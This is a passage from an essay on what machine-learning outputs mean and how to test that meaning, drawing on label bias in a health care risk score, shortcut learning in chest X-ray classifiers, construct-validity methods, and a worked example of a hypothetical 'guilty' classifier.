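It is harder to tell how much has changed in practice. The study did not name the program, and eight large insurers declined to comment on it, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Researchers now commonly cite the case as a warning. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the problem "label bias" and asks developers whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.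 But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, from 2024, still found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether systems in use produce biased results. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an organisation that pays for health care said it used algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management.

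### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

Even with a good label, a network may learn to recognise something that merely accompanies the labelled condition, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or both. They tested each network on new X-rays from its training hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana.

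They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the pneumonia label than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training hospitals | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had the pneumonia label, so the two smaller drops could be due to chance. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in both columns, but much of its 0.931 had little to do with detecting pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had the label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

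A rough calculation shows why. About 90% of the positive X-rays in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative ones came from the NIH. If we draw one positive and one negative X-ray at random, the rule ranks them correctly 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). In another 26% of draws, both come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time, by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

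The network could easily tell the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to do this correctly identified over 99.9% of the X-rays from both. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

To check that networks use such cues, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, which made the hospital a better cue for pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

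DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, developers trained networks on one collection of X-rays from COVID-19 patients and another from people who were healthy or had other illnesses. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained this way did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere.

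The researchers also edited the images. Moving a left–right marker from a COVID-19 X-ray to a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease, since their decisions sometimes depended on the lungs, but the researchers conclude that such signs account for only a minority of the networks' performance.

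Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut, because some cues occur everywhere. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients arriving at an emergency department.

Recent work suggests that the problem persists. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that makes realistic changes to real chest X-rays, and the results suggest that state-of-the-art networks trained to diagnose several conditions may use shortcuts. One possible cause is that conditions tend to occur together, so a network can use signs of one as evidence for another. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts and lists image resolution and patient demographics among the possible cues. Researchers are also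 looking for shortcuts in models that learn from images paired with text, as in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026).

### Wrong label or wrong cue?

The care-management score predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong label because it differs from need. The pneumonia network's labels were at least roughly about pneumonia, but its scores depended partly on the wrong cue, the hospital.

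Even if the network relies on a wrong cue, its output could still mean disease and sometimes be false. The pneumonia labels are evidence against reading the output as "comes from Mount Sinai", since about two thirds of the X-rays from Mount Sinai had a negative label. So if the network outputs "pneumonia" for a healthy patient because of a metal token, it is natural to say that the output misrepresents the patient's lungs. Someone who thinks that an output represents whatever feature triggers it would have to call this output correct.

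The COVID-19 networks are a harder case because every positive training image came from one collection and every negative image from another. The labels therefore fitted "has COVID-19" and "comes from the first collection" equally well. They also fitted "dates from the pandemic", because the negative images that DeGrave and colleagues used were from 2015 or earlier. Training alone therefore cannot make the output mean COVID-19. Anyone who says it does has to appeal to what the developers intended or what doctors would use it for.

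When a classifier is trained on the wrong label, such as cost instead of illness, its training supports a different meaning. If "high risk" means that a patient is seriously ill, it must get that meaning from the program's stated goal or its use in hospitals, and the score is systematically wrong about Black patients. If training fixes the meaning instead, "high risk" means high cost, the score is accurate, and the hospitals have misunderstood it. Testing the score at another hospital would not reveal the problem if the testers also used cost as the standard.

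The two failures also need different remedies. Engineers can reduce a classifier's reliance on a cue by collecting cases in which the cue does not predict the disease, such as X-rays from hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia. More cases labeled the same way would not have helped the care-management program, which needed a new label.

One system can have both problems. At Mount Sinai, a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia was enough for a positive label, which probably helped make pneumonia look more common there and the hospital a more useful cue. If engineers balanced the rates of positive labels between hospitals, the metal token would be less useful to the network for predicting them. But the Mount Sinai labels would still reflect what radiologists thought worth mentioning, and some patients without pneumonia would still be labeled positive.

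## How can a claim about what an output means be tested?

Researchers found both of these medical failures by checking a system's scores against something other than the records it had learned from. They used patients' chronic illnesses in one case and X-rays from another hospital in the other. Long before machine learning, psychologists developed such checks because they wanted to measure properties nobody can observe directly, like intelligence. They call these properties constructs, and a measurement has construct validity to the degree that it captures the construct its designers say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to computer systems that score people.

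A score first has to be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teachers' effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score probably didn't measure how effective it was.

### Five kinds of evidence

Content validity is the extent to which a measurement covers the whole of a property and nothing else. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into their account over one month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore seem to earn £2,000 a month. The records were correct, but the total was not a monthly income in the ordinary sense.

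Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a more favourable example. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease whose signs doctors can see in photographs of the retina, so there is good medical reason to think that a classifier tested against eye doctors' readings of those photographs assesses the disease. Both checks start from a definition of the property. They can show that a score fits "monthly income" badly, but only after somebody has decided that the score is about monthly income.

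A measurement has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements of the same property. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, got a low score from a model like Clifford's despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. That disagreement is a reason to doubt the model. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two measurements can share the same error. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes.

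Disagreement between tests can also have more than one explanation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as reasoning or of faults such as bias. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly. Some of the benchmarks may be faulty, or their designers may have understood words like "bias" differently.

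A measurement has discriminant validity if it does not vary with a property it is not supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure bias, produced model rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this idea into a statistical test. The analyst picks an outcome that the score should predict and a rival outcome that it should not, then converts the score into a probability of each. The score passes if its loss is reliably lower for the intended outcome than for the rival. In Coston's test, COMPAS scores from Broward County did not pass with rearrest within two years as the intended outcome and being under 25 as the rival. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, since a larger sample might reverse it.

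Another reason for caution is that the test favours rare outcomes. Suppose 20% of defendants are under 25, the police rearrest 45%, and a score carries no information about either. The best forecast is then to give every defendant a probability of 0.20 for being under 25 and 0.45 for rearrest, which yields average Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.25. The lower Brier score for youth would make the score seem to predict youth better, although it predicts neither. COMPAS did slightly better for rearrest (0.70) than for youth (0.69) on the AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is.

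Predictive validity is the extent to which a measurement predicts things related to the property but not used to build the measurement, such as chronic illness in the study of the care-management score. If a program's "guilty" tracks who committed crimes, DNA tests done years later should implicate the people it marked guilty more often than other defendants. The same would be true of a program that tracked convictions, if courts are usually right. Jacobs and Wallach say this kind of validity is mainly about whether a measurement is useful, not what it means.

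Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measurement. Some schools responded to effectiveness scores by teaching to the test, which probably made a high score weaker evidence of good teaching. Harm alone does not show that a score is false, because an accurate score can also do harm.

### An order of work

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a four-step procedure from educational testing. Researchers state the claim they want to draw from a score and the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. The paper's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set from new pictures, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore better evidence of which model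 is best than of how often that model will be right.

Testing a claim about meaning with this procedure also requires a list of rival meanings. For "guilty", the list would include the readings that came up in court, such as "the defendant committed the act" and "a court would convict". *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a score for calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The score reflects the likelihood of "adverse child welfare related outcomes", which could mean that someone will hurt the child or that officials will take the child away.

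Designers often leave this work unfinished. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% included evidence of construct validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend agreeing on an explicit definition before building the measuring instrument. People who could not follow an argument about software, such as most defendants, could then still debate what it should measure.

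The next step is to find out who recorded the training labels and by what rule. This can reveal possible meanings that nobody had considered. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of its systems learned that asthma *lowered* the risk, probably because doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate. The death counts were correct, but "low risk" could mean "unlikely to die with the care such patients usually get" or "unlikely to die with the same care as everyone else". Doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know the second.

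Testers then have to find cases that fit one candidate meaning but not another. How hard this is depends on why the records lack the property of interest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes properties that nobody can observe, such as a person's true criminal behaviour, from those that nobody has collected for practical reasons, such as detailed assessments of patients' health needs. A hospital could pay for the missing assessments, but a court's auditors would have to search for unusual cases, such as convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

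Real cases differ in many ways at once, so testers should also make pairs of cases that differ in only one. Suppose the program reads case files, and the testers add the same detailed confession to two copies of a file. In one copy, the police obtained the confession lawfully. In the other, they obtained it by a trick that makes it inadmissible but no less believable. Both confessions are evidence that the defendant committed the act, but only the lawful one can help to convict. If both move the output towards "guilty" by the same amount, the output is probably not tracking whether the defendant is convicted.

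These tests need repeating once a court adopts the program. If judges start to follow its output, convictions will match that output more often even though the program is unchanged. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to keep a "Validity Case" that states the exact claim they rely on, the evidence for it and the uses it permits. It also sets out what to do if the claim fails, such as withdrawing it or reconsidering past decisions.

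The last step is to compare the results with what users take the output to mean and what they infer from it. In one of Mukundan and colleagues' examples, a system predicts how long job applicants would stay in the job, and an employer takes a low score as a sign that an applicant is not diligent. Testers could find out how judges understand "guilty" by showing them a printout with that word on it, telling them that the defendant was innocent but convicted, and asking whether the printout was wrong.

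### Fifty cases in a thousand

Suppose auditors know, for each of 1,000 closed cases, whether the defendant committed the act and whether the court convicted. The two facts agree in 950 cases, and the program's output matches both every time. In the other 50, the output matches the court's decision 44 times and the truth about the act 6 times.

| Cases | Output matches "was convicted" | Output matches "committed the act" |
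|---|---|---|
| The two facts agree (950) | 950 | 950 |
| The two facts differ (50) | 44 | 6 |
| All (1,000) | 994 (99.4%) | 956 (95.6%) |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the program as 95.6% accurate about who committed the crime, but a program that only copied the court's verdicts would be 95% accurate by the same measure. The 99.4% figure is also misleading on its own, because a reader who thinks "guilty" means that the defendant committed the crime will assume the program is almost never wrong about that.

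If the output were equally likely to match either fact, it would match conviction in 44 or more of the 50 cases only about once in 60 million tests. But a random sample of 100 cases would contain only about five like these, so the auditors would have to search for them specifically.

They should also check which of the court's mistakes the program repeats. Suppose the 50 cases consist of 20 innocent people whom the court convicted and 30 guilty people whom it acquitted. The program might print "guilty" for 18 of the 20 and "not guilty" for 26 of the 30, matching the court in 44 cases. It would then have repeated 90% of the wrongful convictions.

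The auditors can compare only the candidate meanings on their list. The output may instead depend on how confidently the police wrote up the case, which may also have influenced the judges. The auditors could check this by running the classifier on pairs of files that differ only in tone. The 50 cases may also be unusual, since the truth eventually came out in all of them.

With ordinary court records, the auditors could not have run the test at all. Mukundan and colleagues give the mathematical reason. Let *o* be everything on record about a case and *z* a hidden fact, such as whether the defendant committed the act. The joint probability is then

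p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Records can establish p(o), but they place no limit on q, the chance of the hidden fact given what is on record. If a court convicted 600 people, its records look the same whether all 600 committed the crimes or only 580 did. More records of the same kind would not help, so auditors need a different kind of evidence or an assumption they can defend.

### The same count on two readings

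In the example, the auditors know who committed the act, yet they still can't say what "guilty" means, because two readings fit every number in the table. The output was false 6 times if it means that the court convicted, and 44 times if it means that the defendant committed the act.

An auditor may not need to decide whether the output is about the act or the verdict. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two views of validity. On the first, validity belongs to the measurement itself, for example because the measured property causes the result. On the second, which they adopt for their purposes, validity belongs to the interpretation that someone puts on the result. An auditor who takes the second view can report that the output is poor evidence about the act whenever the court may have erred, and can tell judges not to rely on it in those cases. That would protect many defendants, but it would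 not settle whether the printouts about the 18 innocent people were false or were accurate reports of the verdicts.

Testing a claim about what an output means requires a standard for when the output is correct, and the main theories disagree about what sets that standard. Suppose a program outputs "guilty", and its training labels recorded verdicts, but the people who prepared the labels meant to mark who was really guilty.

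| What sets the standard | What "guilty" represents | False outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The property that the labelled cases share | the court convicted | 6 |
| The property that the labellers meant to mark | the defendant committed the act | 44 |
| Use by a judge who wants to punish offenders | the defendant committed the act | 44 |
| Use by a defence lawyer advising clients on their pleas | the court convicted | 6 |

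The first two standards come from training, and the last two apply Ruth Millikan's theory to different users. On Karen Neander's theory, the output would represent some feature of the case file that the network learned to respond to during training. These 1,000 cases do not show what that feature is, so nobody could count the errors.

Cappelen and Dever take from Timothy Williamson a principle that favours the theory on which interpreters gain the most knowledge. This principle could support either reading of "guilty". More outputs are true if the word is about conviction (994) than if it is about the act (956). But a judge who has yet to decide a case learns little of use from a forecast of the verdict, and a great deal from being told correctly who did it. Which reading the principle favours therefore depends on how much more valuable it is to know who did it than to know the verdict.

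A different test result would not have changed the table's second column. If the output had matched the act in 44 of the 50 cases, someone who thinks the labels' shared property fixes the content would still say that "guilty" means conviction, but would have to accept 44 false outputs instead of 6. The test cannot refute such a theory, but it shows how much error the theory implies. Forty-four errors in 1,000 is not absurd. It would be harder to believe that an output represents the act if it were wrong about the act in most cases of every kind.

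### Could the supplier just publish a definition?

If nature and history don't settle what an output means, the supplier might settle it by defining the output. The Public Safety Assessment, used in American courts, takes nine facts about a defendant and estimates what will happen if the court releases them before trial. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) lists "new criminal activity", or NCA, as one of the predicted outcomes. In APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, NCA stands for "New Criminal Arrest". The project's web page *How the PSA Works* now describes the tool as estimating whether people will appear in court and "remain arrest-free".

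If the formula stayed the same, changing the wording didn't change any defendant's score or what it tracked. The later wording is still an improvement, because police records can show whether a claim about arrests is true. It also commits the publisher to a definite claim, so a defendant's lawyer can now object when a prosecutor presents the score as a prediction of crime.

The definition may not match what the law requires. Under a California statute quoted by Sacramento County Probation (2022), validating a risk assessment tool includes measuring its accuracy about the risk to public safety "due to the commission of a new criminal offense". A county whose tool predicts arrests would also need to argue that arrests are a good enough guide to offences. A supplier who wants a determinate output also has to say whether "arrest" includes an arrest that leads to no charge.

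A definition cannot change what a program detects, as the relabelled mole checker showed. But when training and use leave two possible meanings, and the output tracks both fairly well, a published definition seems a reasonable way to choose between them, much as a legislature can decide what counts as a "vehicle" in a parking law. This works best for future outputs. If a supplier publishes a definition in June, it is weak evidence of what a printout meant when a judge relied on it in March.

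Suppliers also have a motive to choose the definition that makes their classifier look most accurate. In the 1,000 cases, replacing "committed the act" with "was convicted" in the manual would cut the errors from 44 to 6 without changing any printouts. The supplier should therefore have to publish the definition before the test, and auditors should also report how often the outputs agree with the rival definitions.

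Judges may never read the manual. If they keep taking "guilty" to mean that the defendant did it, the printouts will mislead them in the same 44 cases, regardless of the official definition. The supplier would do better to change the word on the screen to something like "a court would probably convict". Auditors could then show judges the new wording and ask them again which of the 50 printouts were wrong.
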